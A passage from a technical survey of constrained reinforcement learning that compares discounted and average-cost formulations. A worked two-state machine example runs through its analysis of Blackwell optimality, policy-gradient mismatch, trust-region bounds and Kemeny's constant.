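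The error reverses if the machine starts Hot. The normalized discounted cost is then (1 − γ + γa)/(1 − γ + γ(a + b)). At γ = 0.99, this cost is 0.84 for the always-slow policy, although its average cost is 0.2. No other policy has a lower discounted cost from Hot, so the discounted problem has no feasible policy, and it stays infeasible until γ reaches about 0.9996. At γ = 0.9999 the solution is too cautious, with an average cost of 0.275 and an average reward of 0.850 instead of 0.867.

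So at γ = 0.99, whether a policy passes depends entirely on the starting state, which has no effect on the average cost. Every policy passes if it starts in Cool and fails if it starts in Hot. In practice, wrongly passing a policy is the more likely error, because simulators usually restart in a safe state.

A designer could repair the constraint by changing the threshold. When the process starts in Cool, the threshold on the discounted cost that gives exactly the right policy is 0.066 at γ = 0.99 and 0.222 at γ = 0.999. But calculating these thresholds requires the transition probabilities, and a designer who knew those could solve the linear program directly.

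Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) state more generally, in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the long-run average.

### Blackwell's theorem and binding constraints

In 1962, David Blackwell proved that every decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Such a Blackwell-optimal policy also achieves the best possible average reward. If this result carried over to constraints, raising γ far enough would eliminate the error from discounting entirely.

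*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that, in an unconstrained problem, some policy stays optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. The proof considers only deterministic policies, which is enough without a constraint but may not be with one. The discounted value of such a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies and states, there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which no two policies change order in any state, and a policy that is optimal beyond that point remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

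Without the constraint, running this machine fast all the time is optimal at every discount factor. Discounting the reward therefore does no harm here, so all the harm shown in the table comes from the constraint.

With the constraint, the optimal policy randomizes, and there are infinitely many policies to choose from. The probability of choosing fast falls from 0.524 at γ = 0.999 to 0.267 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.241 at γ = 0.99999, and it reaches 5/21 (about 0.238) only in the limit as γ approaches 1. No discount factor below 1 is high enough that the optimal policy stops changing. When the process starts in Cool, the discounted optimum exceeds the threshold of 0.3 at every discount factor below 1.

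Blackwell's result still holds in two cases. The first is when the unconstrained optimum already satisfies the constraint, as it would if the threshold were 0.6. The second is when the operator may use only deterministic policies and none of them has an average cost exactly at the threshold. There are then finitely many candidates again, and for γ close enough to 1 the same policies satisfy the discounted and average constraints. For the machine, this happens above γ ≈ 0.9973, where always slow is the only deterministic policy that satisfies the discounted constraint. Restricting the operator to deterministic policies lowers the reward from 0.867 to 0.8.

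*Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when there are infinitely many alternatives. It studies robust decision processes, where the designer knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities and plans for the worst case in that set. In one counterexample, the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so no single policy remains optimal.

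Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't specify how large the discount factor must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and they derive an upper bound on it without assuming anything about the structure of the process. But the bound depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't have.

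### Is there a discounted optimum to look for?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes the more radical objection that for tasks that never end, discounting combined with a neural network doesn't define a best policy.

Their argument starts from the textbook definition that a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. An optimal policy exists when a table can represent every policy. A network can represent only some policies, and possibly none of them is best in every state. Suppose a network can't tell two states apart. Pressing left earns 1 a step in the first state, pressing right earns 1 a step in the second, and the process stays in each for thousands of steps. With γ = 0.99, "always left" has the higher value from the first state and "always right" from the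 second, so the definition doesn't rank either policy above the other.

The natural remedy is to combine the values from different states into one weighted average. Naik and colleagues consider several choices of weights:

- The starting distribution. They reject it because an unending task may never return to the states where it began.
- Some other fixed set of weights. Someone has to choose these and tell the agent about them, so the task is no longer the original one.
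- The policy's own stationary distribution. The weighted sum of discounted values, multiplied by 1 − γ, then equals the average reward exactly, whatever the discount factor.

The same equality holds for costs, as the machine example shows. Under the always-fast policy at γ = 0.99, the normalized discounted cost is 0.142 starting from Cool and 0.858 starting from Hot. The machine spends half its time in each state, so the average over states is the mean of the two numbers, 0.5.

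Despite that equality, ordinary discounted algorithms can fail to maximize the average, because they pick actions by their discounted value in the current state without accounting for how the choice changes the share of time spent in each state. Naik and colleagues describe a process with a single decision, where going left earns 1 at once and going right earns 2 after five steps. At γ = 0.8 the delayed reward is worth less than 1, so a greedy discounted method goes left. Changing γ changes which policy the method looks for.

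Naik and colleagues' title is too strong, because discounted reinforcement learning can have an ordinary objective. TRPO and its relatives maximize the expected discounted sum from a starting distribution. This assigns one number to every policy, and it ranks the two policies in the left-right example according to where runs begin. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it measures the wrong thing in an unending task, but it is still an objective. Both definitions remain problematic. The statewise one may have no solution among the policies a network can represent, and the solution to the start-weighted one depends on a starting distribution the designer may not care about.

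For a cost constraint, only the second half of the dilemma matters, because the constraint compares a single number with a threshold. Any discounted method therefore has to fix a starting distribution, and this choice can have a large effect, as in the machine example. Requiring a discounted cost of at most 0.3 from every state would avoid the choice, but no policy for the machine could meet that requirement at γ = 0.99.

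### Why γ can't simply go up

A discount factor of 0.99999 keeps the machine within about 0.001 of its threshold, but training with a factor that high is difficult for three reasons. We can quantify each one using the machine example.

The first problem is noise. To learn how dangerous a state is, an agent compares the discounted cost of runs that start there with that of runs that start elsewhere. Under the always-fast policy with γ = 0.999, starting in Hot adds 200 to the expected discounted sum (without the factor 1 − γ), and the standard deviation between runs is also about 200. At γ = 0.9999, the difference grows only to 244, but the standard deviation rises to 770, because the sum includes thousands of later steps that have nothing to do with the start. Detecting the difference equally reliably then takes about ten times as many runs, each ten times as long.

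A critic can avoid much of this noise by estimating the rest of a run instead of waiting for it, but it learns slowly when γ is close to 1. In exact dynamic programming, each sweep over the states is guaranteed only to multiply the error by at most γ, so halving the error can take 69 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.9999. Kazemi and colleagues identify this weaker contraction as a cause of slow convergence and potential instability in tasks that never restart.

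The last difficulty is the size of the numbers that the critic has to represent. At γ = 0.9999, the discounted costs of the always-fast policy are 4,878 from Cool and 5,122 from Hot. Almost all of each value is a shared offset, the average cost divided by 1 − γ, which is useless for choosing actions. The effect of a single action is far smaller. Replacing one fast step with a slow one lowers the sum by 0.37. If a network errs by 1% in one state and not in the other, its estimate of the difference between the two values is off by about 50, a fifth of the true difference. Kazemi and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparing actions, where over long horizons the gap between the best action and the next best can become too small for a network to resolve.

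Experiments support this. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four standard algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, on 15 simulated robot tasks that never end. They ran each of the 60 combinations ten times with γ = 0.99 and ten times with γ = 0.999, and scored each by how much its final reward per step exceeded a random policy's. Raising γ to 0.999 lowered the score in 53 of the 60 combinations. Some of the drops were tiny, but in one version of the Humanoid task, where the agent controls a simulated human body, the four algorithms' scores fell by between 42% and 75%. The main exception was a swimming robot task, on which three of the four algorithms improved.

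To test the offset directly, Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward. This can't change which policy is best in an unending task, but it severely hurt performance in almost every combination. On the same Humanoid task, three of the four algorithms finished below the random policy. Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, which is half of what an average-reward method does. It removed the sensitivity to added constants and reduced, but did not eliminate, the losses at high discount factors.

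No single discount factor suits every task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared horizons in three small grid worlds. The best horizons were 16 and 32 steps when the agent had to collect scattered items, between 32 and 512 when it had to reach a goal past lava, and 128 in a maze of four rooms. Practitioners therefore tune γ, which is harmless enough for the reward as long as they judge the result by the undiscounted total. If the same γ also defines the constraint, tuning it changes how much cost the policy may incur. Lowering γ from 0.9999 to 0.999 because training went better would raise the machine's permitted average cost from 0.310 to 0.391, even though the configured threshold would still be 0.3.

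### Undiscounted states, discounted advantages

Common policy gradient code doesn't quite optimize the discounted objective. The policy gradient theorem for discounted sums weights each visited state by γ^t, where t is the time of the visit. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how many implementations of PPO and similar methods instead store the steps of a run in a buffer and sample from it uniformly. The states then follow the stationary distribution, and only the advantages are discounted.

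The discounted distribution can be far from the distribution of states in the buffer of a long run. For the machine under the always-fast policy, starting from Cool, the discounted distribution at γ = 0.99 puts 14% of its weight on Hot, while the buffer puts 50% there. Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the two by 2D(1 − γ)/(1 − βγ), where D and β are constants such that the influence of the starting state after t steps is at most D·β^t. For this policy, D is 0.5 and β is 0.996, and the bound equals the distance exactly. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ only once the effective horizon is longer than the mixing time.

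For reward alone, the mismatch does little harm. Wang and colleagues prove that the biased updates still converge to the discounted optimum for tabular policies. With neural networks on three small tasks, they found that the biased and corrected versions became more alike as γ rose, and that the biased version sometimes learned faster at lower values. An earlier attempt to restore the missing weights in PPO made it worse on some tasks. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) extends the policy improvement lemma behind TRPO to undiscounted sums, which provides part of the theory for dropping the discount instead.

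The reassuring result for tables doesn't hold when a constraint binds. Without a constraint, some policy is best from every state, so the weights on the states don't matter as long as they are all positive. Under a binding constraint, the best policy from Cool differs from the best policy from Hot, so which policy is best overall depends on the weights.

The mismatch may be welcome when the goal is to control the average cost, since the states at least have the right distribution. It is also easy to measure the average cost without discounting and compare it with the threshold, which leaves the discount only in the advantages. This hybrid can work for the machine. At γ = 0.99, replacing one fast step with a slow one appears to lose 0.787 in reward and save 0.106 in cost, while the undiscounted advantages give a loss of 0.25 and a saving of 0.375. Fast and slow therefore tie at a multiplier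 of 7.4 instead of 2/3, but a program that raises the multiplier while the measured average cost is too high could still reach 7.4.

The hybrid works here because the machine has only one decision, so any sufficiently large multiplier on cost shifts that decision in the right direction. A larger process may have several ways to save cost, some of which take effect late. At γ = 0.99, a cost that an action causes 1,000 steps later enters its advantage with a weight of about 0.00004. A multiplier large enough to make such a cost count would make every immediate cost overwhelming. The agent would then cut near-term costs, even where cutting delayed ones would sacrifice less reward.

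### Average-reward TRPO and later comparisons

*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) is the best-known test of dropping the discount. It adapts TRPO to average reward. The resulting algorithm, ATRPO, uses a critic to estimate the bias function and subtracts the measured average reward from the reward at each step. The paper also shows that the improvement guarantees behind TRPO and CPO become vacuous as γ approaches 1, which the next section explains.

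They compared the two methods on three robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), with 10 random seeds and 10 million training steps per run. When a robot fell during training, the agent received a penalty of 100 and continued from a random starting state, so the task never ended. In evaluation, a run stopped at the first fall or at a fixed maximum length, and the score was the undiscounted total reward. TRPO used its best discount factor on each task.

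TRPO did as well as ATRPO on HalfCheetah, the simplest task, but ATRPO did much better on Ant and Humanoid. Its score on Humanoid was 50.1% higher than TRPO's over runs of up to 1,000 steps and 913% higher over runs of up to 10,000.

The second figure mostly reflects falls. Zhang and Ross report that the Humanoid trained with discounting ran faster at first but moved erratically. Half of its runs ended within about 450 steps, and the longest lasted 4,806. The average-reward agent completed all 10,000 steps with every seed. Because a fall that ends the run forfeits much more reward in a 10,000-step test than in a 1,000-step one, the gap between the methods grows with the length of the test. TRPO's best discount factor on Humanoid was 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 steps. Higher values should have given the agent more incentive to stay upright, but they didn't train as well.

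These results are five years old, and the comparison had no cost constraint. Later work mostly agrees. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reviews several average-reward methods that outperformed their discounted counterparts on MuJoCo, especially on long tasks, and extends SAC to the average-reward setting. Kazemi and colleagues (2026) also found average-reward learning more effective than discounted methods in tasks without restarts, though in small processes with goals stated in logic.

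Average-reward methods have to estimate the average reward while they learn, which is a source of instability that discounted methods without reward centering don't have. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, trained an average-reward version of deep Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout and found that the usual way of updating this estimate can make it diverge. They traced part of the problem to an equality that holds when values are stored in a table but not when a deep network approximates them. A different update reduced the problem.

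The other finding is that an agent can raise its average reward by falling repeatedly. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trained a one-legged hopping robot in a task that continues after each fall. In most runs the agent reached a higher average reward than one trained in episodes, but its total reward per episode was far lower. It had learned to dive forward, fall and start again, which covers ground faster than hopping. Removing a constant bonus from the reward and adding a penalty for falling fixed this. The problem was the original reward, which did not penalize falls, rather than the use of an average. This is a good reason to treat falls as a separate cost with its own threshold, which none of these comparisons did. The direct comparison of CPO with its average-cost counterpart, ACPO, is covered with the trust-region methods.

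### When a discounted problem does approximate an average one

None of this makes discounting useless as a tool for computing averages. For a process with one recurrent set, the normalized discounted cost is close to

average cost + (1 − γ) · (bias of the starting state),

and the error in this approximation vanishes faster than 1 − γ. Under always fast, the cost bias of Cool is −125, so at γ = 0.9999 the formula gives 0.5 − 0.0125 = 0.4875, and the exact value is 0.4878.

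The gap is at most (1 − γ) times the span of the bias function, which is its highest value minus its lowest. Setting γ = 1 − ε/H, where H is an upper bound on the span, therefore guarantees a result within ε of the average. Most theorems that reduce average problems to discounted ones build on this idea.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) traces how the choice of the discount factor γ developed. An early version set γ = 1 − ε/τ, where τ is the longest mixing time of any policy, so every policy had to mix. A later one replaced τ with H, the span of the optimal policy's bias, which is finite in every finite process and never more than eight times τ. With this choice, Zurek and Chen prove that about S·A·H/ε² samples are enough to find a policy within ε of the best average reward in a weakly communicating process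 with S states and A actions. No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. For multichain processes, they add a second quantity, B, the longest expected time that any policy spends in states it will eventually leave for good.

*Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* (2024) shows how to learn from a single unbroken run as well, by tuning the discount factor and capping the span of the estimated values. The total reward lost to learning then grows only like √T over T steps, even if some policies don't visit every state.

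The result closest to deep learning practice dates from 2001. As Zhang and Ross recount, Baxter and Bartlett showed that the gradient of the discounted objective closely approximates the gradient of the average if 1/(1 − γ) is large compared with the mixing time. This applies to policies with adjustable weights, including neural ones. The machine's mixing time is 250 to 400 steps, which suggests, as a rough rule, that a γ of 0.99 is far too low, 0.999 is doubtful and 0.9999 is reasonable, consistent with the table.

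A full reduction for constrained problems arrived only recently. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2026) estimate the transition probabilities from a simulator that can start in any state with any action, then search for a multiplier. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may miss the threshold by up to ε, and the method needs about S·A·(B + H)/ε² samples. Under strict feasibility, the policy must meet the threshold, and the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack of the safest policy. In the machine example ζ is 0.1, so strict feasibility takes about a hundred times as many samples. Wei and colleagues also shift the threshold by a small margin, loosening it for relaxed feasibility and tightening it for strict feasibility, much as the threshold of 0.066 fixed the machine example.

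The algorithm sets the discount factor to γ = 1 − ε₀/(4(B + H)), which is much closer to 1 than the machine needs. For relaxed feasibility, ε₀ is a quarter of ε. H covers both the reward and the cost under every policy. For the machine, B is 0 because every policy keeps returning to both states, and H is 400, the span of the cost bias under always slow. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives an effective horizon of 640,000 steps, but according to the table, 10,000 steps already bring the average cost to about 0.31. The formula's horizon is longer because the theorem has to cover the worst process with the same B and H, which is much harder than the machine.

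All these results require a number that describes how slow the process is: a mixing time, a bias span or a transient time. The constrained ones typically require the slack as well. The algorithm by Yu, Bae and Lee uses finite stretches of the run instead of a discount, but it still takes as inputs the spans of the optimal policy's reward and cost biases and a lower bound on the slack. An agent in a new environment doesn't know any of these numbers, and if it guesses too low, the method can fail with no sign that the guess is wrong. Someone who watched the machine for 100 steps from Cool would probably never see it overheat, and would conclude that γ = 0.99 was high enough.

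Convergence proofs for discounted methods also do not always carry over to the average when γ is set high. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) points out that discounted analyses use the starting distribution to guarantee every state a minimum weight. For an average, the influence of the start dies out, so a proof has to control how the stationary distribution shifts when the policy changes.

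## Predicting how a policy update changes the average cost

A low discount factor changes the constraint and a high one makes training difficult, so the natural alternative is to use the undiscounted average cost. Before each update, the algorithm must predict whether the new policy's average cost will be at or below the threshold, using only data from the current policy. Measuring the average cost directly would take thousands of steps for every candidate policy. An exact formula for the change in average cost exists, but it requires data from running the new policy. In practice, the algorithm uses an approximation of the formula, and the theory bounds the error.

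### The difference identity

Let π be the current policy, π′ the new one, and V the cost bias function of π. The cost advantage of action a in state s is

A(s, a) = c(s, a) − J_c(π) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where s′ is the next state. This is the immediate cost above the average, plus the change in expected future excess cost.

Now average both sides over an endless run of π′. The cost c averages to J_c(π′), and J_c(π) is a constant. The last two terms cancel, because s′ is simply the state one step later, and in the long run every step has the same distribution over states. What remains is

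J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′.

Zhang and Ross prove this identity for rewards in unichain processes, extending a result for discounted rewards that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The proof is the same for costs. It involves no approximation, so the identity holds however different the two policies are.

For the machine, suppose the current policy is always slow and the new one is the optimal mix, which runs fast with probability 5/21 in Cool. Under always slow, being Hot instead of Cool adds 400 to the expected total cost. A fast step raises the chance of overheating by 0.0015, so its cost advantage is 0.0015 × 400 = 0.6. The new policy takes such a step 5/21 of the time in Cool, so the average advantage there is 0.6 × 5/21 = 1/7. Hot offers no choice, so the advantage there is zero. The new policy spends 0.7 of its time in Cool, which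 gives 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1. This equals the increase in average cost from 0.2 to 0.3.

The 0.7 is difficult to predict because the share of time that the new policy spends in each state is unknown until someone runs it. A critic can estimate the old policy's advantages from old data (the next section explains how), and the program has just computed the new policy's action probabilities.

### The surrogate

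The usual solution is to use the old policy's state distribution instead. The result is called the surrogate:

J_c(π′) ≈ J_c(π) + E[A(s, a)], with s drawn from d_π and a from π′.

The program can estimate this from stored steps by multiplying each recorded advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), which corrects for how much more or less often the new policy takes that action. This works only if the old policy sometimes took the action too.

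For the update above, the surrogate predicts 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/7 = 0.314, slightly more than the true 0.3. The error shrinks faster than the update does. If the probability of running fast rises only a tenth as far, to 0.024, the error falls about ninetyfold, from 0.0143 to 0.00016. This happens because the error is the product of the average advantage and the shift in the state distribution, and both shrink with the update.

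A bound follows directly. The surrogate's error is the sum over states of the new policy's average advantage in that state, multiplied by the change in the state's share of time. Let ε be the largest absolute value of that average advantage in any state. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The error is then at most

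2ε × (total variation distance between d_π′ and d_π).

The table applies this to four updates. In the last one, the machine also has a fan, and switching it off halves the chance of cooling from 0.002 to 0.001.

| Update | Old average cost | Surrogate's prediction | True new average cost | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow to optimal mix | 0.200 | 0.314 | 0.300 | 0.029 |
| Always slow to always fast | 0.200 | 0.680 | 0.500 | 0.360 |
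| Always fast to always slow | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Always slow, fan switched off | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.333 | 0.107 |

In the first three rows, the surrogate overestimates the average cost. Running fast more often leaves the machine with less time in Cool, and so with fewer chances to run fast. The surrogate doesn't account for this. It underestimates the cost of switching off the fan, because this harmful action takes place in Hot and makes the machine spend more time there. A program that checked only the surrogate would accept this update, since the predicted cost of 0.28 is within the threshold of 0.3, but the true average cost is 0.333.

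The bound is at least as large as the error in all four rows, but computing it requires the distance between the two stationary distributions, one of which is still unknown. To get a usable guarantee, we have to bound that distance using a quantity the program can calculate in advance, such as how much the action probabilities change.

### How the discounted guarantee collapses

For discounted costs, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a bound of this kind. Write TV(s) for the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s. Multiplied by (1 − γ), so that it is on the scale of a cost per step, their bound is

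change in normalized discounted cost ≤ E[A_γ(s, a)] + (2γ·ε_γ/(1 − γ)) · E[TV(s)],

with states drawn from the old policy's discounted distribution and actions in the first term from the new policy. The subscripts mark discounted versions of the quantities above. The first term is the surrogate and the second is a penalty for moving the policy.

As γ approaches 1, the advantages, ε_γ and the state distribution all approach their undiscounted versions, which are finite, but the factor 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit. If the policies differ in a state that the old one visits and ε isn't zero, the upper bound on cost therefore tends to plus infinity. Zhang and Ross prove the matching result for reward, where the guaranteed improvement tends to minus infinity. For the original discounted sums, the penalty grows even faster, as 1/(1 − γ)². The penalty in the earlier bound from *Trust Region Policy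 Optimization* (2015) also grows at this rate, and it uses the largest policy change in any state instead of the average change.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) states the collapse as a "TRPO vanishing theorem". The bound justifies an update only if the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most (1 − γ)/(8γ) in every state. At γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.0013, so no action's probability may change by more than about 0.13 percentage points. At γ = 1 the threshold is zero, so the policy cannot change.

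These results prove that the guarantee vanishes, but not that an algorithm fails, because the algorithms don't apply the penalty. Achiam and colleagues note that the penalty is large for discount factors near 1 and would force small steps, so CPO replaces it with a trust region whose size the user sets, as TRPO does with its own penalty. The radius in the vanishing theorem is therefore the one that the proof supports, which can be far smaller than the radius used in the software. According to Zhang and Ross, Chen Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that trust-region methods such as CPO can't handle average cost constraints. Zhang and Ross reject this claim, and a bound that stays finite supports their position.

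Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, show that the older bounds collapse as γ approaches 1 because of the proof technique. They observe that TRPO and related algorithms work best in experiments with γ near 1, such as 0.99 and 0.995, where those bounds give almost no guarantee. They also point out that a discounted state distribution is the stationary distribution of a process that restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step and otherwise continues as before. Changing the policy changes the transitions of this restarting process, so the question becomes how far its stationary distribution moves.

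The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from assuming that a difference between the two state distributions fades only through discounting, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). In most processes, the difference also fades by itself. Under the machine's optimal mix, the starting state's influence shrinks by about 0.29% per step, so its undiscounted total is only 350. Dai and Gluzman replace 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that measures this total for the new policy. As γ approaches 1, their bound approaches a finite bound for averages. The thesis *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same kind of bound for costs.

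Here are both penalties for the update from always slow to the optimal mix, starting in Cool:

| Discount factor | True change in normalized cost | Surrogate | Penalty with 1/(1 − γ) | Penalty of Dai and Gluzman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 0.999 | 0.079 | 0.087 | 41.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.9999 | 0.098 | 0.111 | 528 | 17.9 |
| None (average) | 0.100 | 0.114 | infinite | 19.0 |

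The surrogate is close to the true value in every row. The original penalty grows rapidly, while the refined one levels off at 19, which keeps the guarantee finite. But the machine's average cost can't exceed 1, so a guarantee with a penalty of 19 is also much too loose to certify this update.

### Kemeny's constant

Zhang and Ross work with the average from the start. Let P and P′ be the matrices of transition probabilities under the old and new policies, and write the stationary distributions d and d′ as rows of numbers. One step of a policy leaves its own stationary distribution unchanged, so d = dP and d′ = d′P′. Therefore

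(d′ − d)(I − P′) = d′ − d − d′ + dP′ = dP′ − d = d(P′ − P),

where I is the identity matrix. The right-hand side describes how the old distribution moves if the new policy runs for a single step.

To solve for d′ − d we would like to divide by I − P′, but this matrix has no inverse. Adding the matrix Π′, whose rows all equal d′, makes it invertible. This doesn't alter the equation, since (d′ − d)Π′ is zero when both distributions sum to 1. The result is the perturbation identity:

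d′ − d = d(P′ − P)Z′, with Z′ = (I − P′ + Π′)⁻¹.

Z′, the fundamental matrix of the new process, converts a one-step disturbance into its total long-run effect. If the machine starts in the always-slow distribution, one step of the optimal mix moves an extra 0.8 × 5/21 × 0.0015 = 0.000286 of probability from Cool to Hot. Z′ multiplies this by 350, giving the true shift of 0.1.

The next task is to bound how much Z′ can magnify a disturbance. Zhang and Ross rewrite it using M′(s, s′), the expected number of steps that the new policy takes to get from s to s′. Each row of P′ − P sums to zero, so parts of Z′ that are the same in every row have no effect, and Z′ can be replaced by a matrix with the entries

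−M′(s, s′)·d′(s′) off the diagonal, and 1 − M′(s, s)·d′(s) on it.

The expected time to return to a state is 1 divided by the fraction of time spent there, so every diagonal entry is 1 − 1 = 0. The magnification is at most the largest row sum of absolute values. For row s, this sum is the expected number of steps from s to a state drawn from d′, minus the 1 contributed by returning to s.

This expected number of steps is Kemeny's constant, κ. It doesn't depend on the starting state, even though some states are much closer to the rest than others. For the optimal mix, a Cool machine takes 1,167 steps on average to overheat, and the target is Hot with probability 0.3, giving 350. A Hot machine takes only 500 steps on average to cool, but the target is Cool with probability 0.7, also giving 350. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) explains this through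 bias functions. If every state gives the same reward, no starting state has an advantage, so all the biases are equal. The expected numbers of steps from each state equal these biases up to a constant shift, so they must be equal too.

There are two conventions for κ. The background section counts a target equal to the starting state as zero steps away, which makes κ equal to 1/(a + b) for the machine, or 400 under always slow. Zhang and Ross count the full time to return, which adds exactly 1, so their κ is 401 and the factor κ − 1 in their bound is 400. The rest of this section follows their convention.

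The final step bounds the disturbance itself. The old distribution can't change by more in one step than the action probabilities do, so the absolute changes in d(P′ − P) add up to at most 2·E[TV(s)], with s drawn from d. Since total variation is half the sum of absolute differences,

total variation distance between d′ and d ≤ (κ* − 1) · E[TV(s)].

Here κ* is the largest Kemeny's constant of any policy, which Zhang and Ross use because the new policy's own value is unknown in advance. Combined with the earlier error bound, this gives

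|J_c(π′) − J_c(π) − surrogate change| ≤ 2ε · (κ* − 1) · E[TV(s)].

(Their version replaces ε with a slightly larger quantity, the average absolute advantage in the worst state.) Maximizing the corresponding lower bound on reward would never make the average reward worse, because keeping the old policy guarantees a change of zero. This requires exact advantages and the transition matrix, so practical methods use a trust region here as well. The section on trust-region updates covers the resulting guarantee on cost violations.

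The argument requires an ergodic process because a unichain process may have states that the run eventually leaves for good, and the expected time to reach them can be infinite. For unichain processes, Zhang and Ross stop at the perturbation identity and replace κ* − 1 with ζ*, the largest row sum of absolute values in the fundamental matrix of any policy. For the machine, ζ* is about 639, compared with 400.

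Neither version covers every process that a neural policy might face. In the two-room example from the exact solution, κ is about 500 if the agent leaves each room with probability of roughly 0.001 per step. It grows without limit as that probability falls to zero, so κ* is infinite. This reflects a real danger, because when the agent almost never leaves either room, a tiny change in one of these probabilities can move most of its time from one room to the other.

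### How loose the bound is

For the update from always slow to the optimal mix, the policies differ by 5/21 in Cool and not at all in Hot, so the average policy change is 0.8 × 5/21 = 0.19. The bound on the change in the stationary distribution is then 400 × 0.19, or about 76, while the actual change is 0.1 and total variation distance can never exceed 1. The unichain version of the bound is about 122.

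Almost all of the excess comes from the last step of the proof, which treats a change in action probabilities as if different actions always led to different states. Fast and slow lead to different states only 0.15% of the time in Cool, so this step overstates the disturbance by a factor of 1/0.0015, or 667. The rest comes from using κ* − 1 = 400 instead of the new policy's own value, 350. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* gives bounds that use the change in transition probabilities directly. One of them limits the shift in Hot's share of time to 0.143, close to the true shift of 0.1, but an agent can't calculate this bound without knowing the transition probabilities.

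Dai and Gluzman prove that their coefficient is the smallest that works for every possible change in the transitions. It is never larger than κ − 1, but the two are equal when there are only two states, so replacing κ − 1 with it wouldn't tighten the bound for the machine.

In large processes the difference can be enormous. Each eigenvalue λ of the transition matrix other than 1 is a factor by which some deviation from the stationary distribution shrinks each step, and κ − 1 is the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over these eigenvalues. If a process with a million states draws each new state at random, regardless of the current one, it reaches its stationary distribution in a single step, so these eigenvalues are all zero. Dai and Gluzman's coefficient is then 1, but κ − 1 is 999,999, because reaching one particular state among a million takes a long time. Kemeny's constant therefore depends on the number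 of states as well as how slowly the process mixes, and the bound has no direct meaning for the continuous states common in robotics.

The guarantee does work for small enough steps, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the step. Suppose the old policy always runs slow and the new one runs fast with probability p. The surrogate predicts a cost of 0.2 + 0.48p, and the penalty is 384p². Their sum stays under the limit of 0.3 up to p ≈ 0.0155, although the true cost stays under it up to p = 0.238. The largest certified update raises the average cost from 0.2 to only 0.207, using 7% of the available slack.

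Trust regions usually limit KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality the average policy change, measured in total variation, is then at most √(KL/2). Agnihotri and colleagues use a KL limit of 0.0001 in their experiments, which allows an average change of 0.007. With the machine's factor of 400, the bound on the shift in the stationary distribution would be 2.8, still above 1. To guarantee a shift of at most 0.05, the KL limit would have to be about 0.00000003. So the bound explains why small steps are safe and why slow processes need smaller ones, but it is far too conservative to use for choosing the step size.

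### A tighter constant that fails

For ACPO, their trust-region method for average costs, Agnihotri and colleagues replace κ* − 1 with a smaller constant, σ*. Their Lemma 3.3 defines σ* as the largest value of (1 − λ)^(−1/2) over all policies and all eigenvalues λ other than 1. They describe their bound as tighter and easier to compute than Zhang and Ross's. For the machine, σ* is 20, while κ* − 1 is 400. The lemma's bound on the shift is then 3.8, which the update above satisfies.

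A two-state example shows that the lemma is false in general. In state 1, action A moves the agent to state 2 with probability 0.005, and action B does so with probability 1. In state 2, the agent returns to state 1 with probability 0.005 whatever it does. Under every policy, the agent keeps visiting both states without a fixed cycle, so the process is ergodic, as the lemma requires.

Suppose the old policy chooses B 1% of the time. It leaves state 1 with probability 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.01495, so it spends 0.005/(0.005 + 0.01495) = 0.2506 of its time there. The new policy never chooses B, so it leaves state 1 with probability 0.005 and spends half of its time there. The stationary distribution has moved by 0.249.

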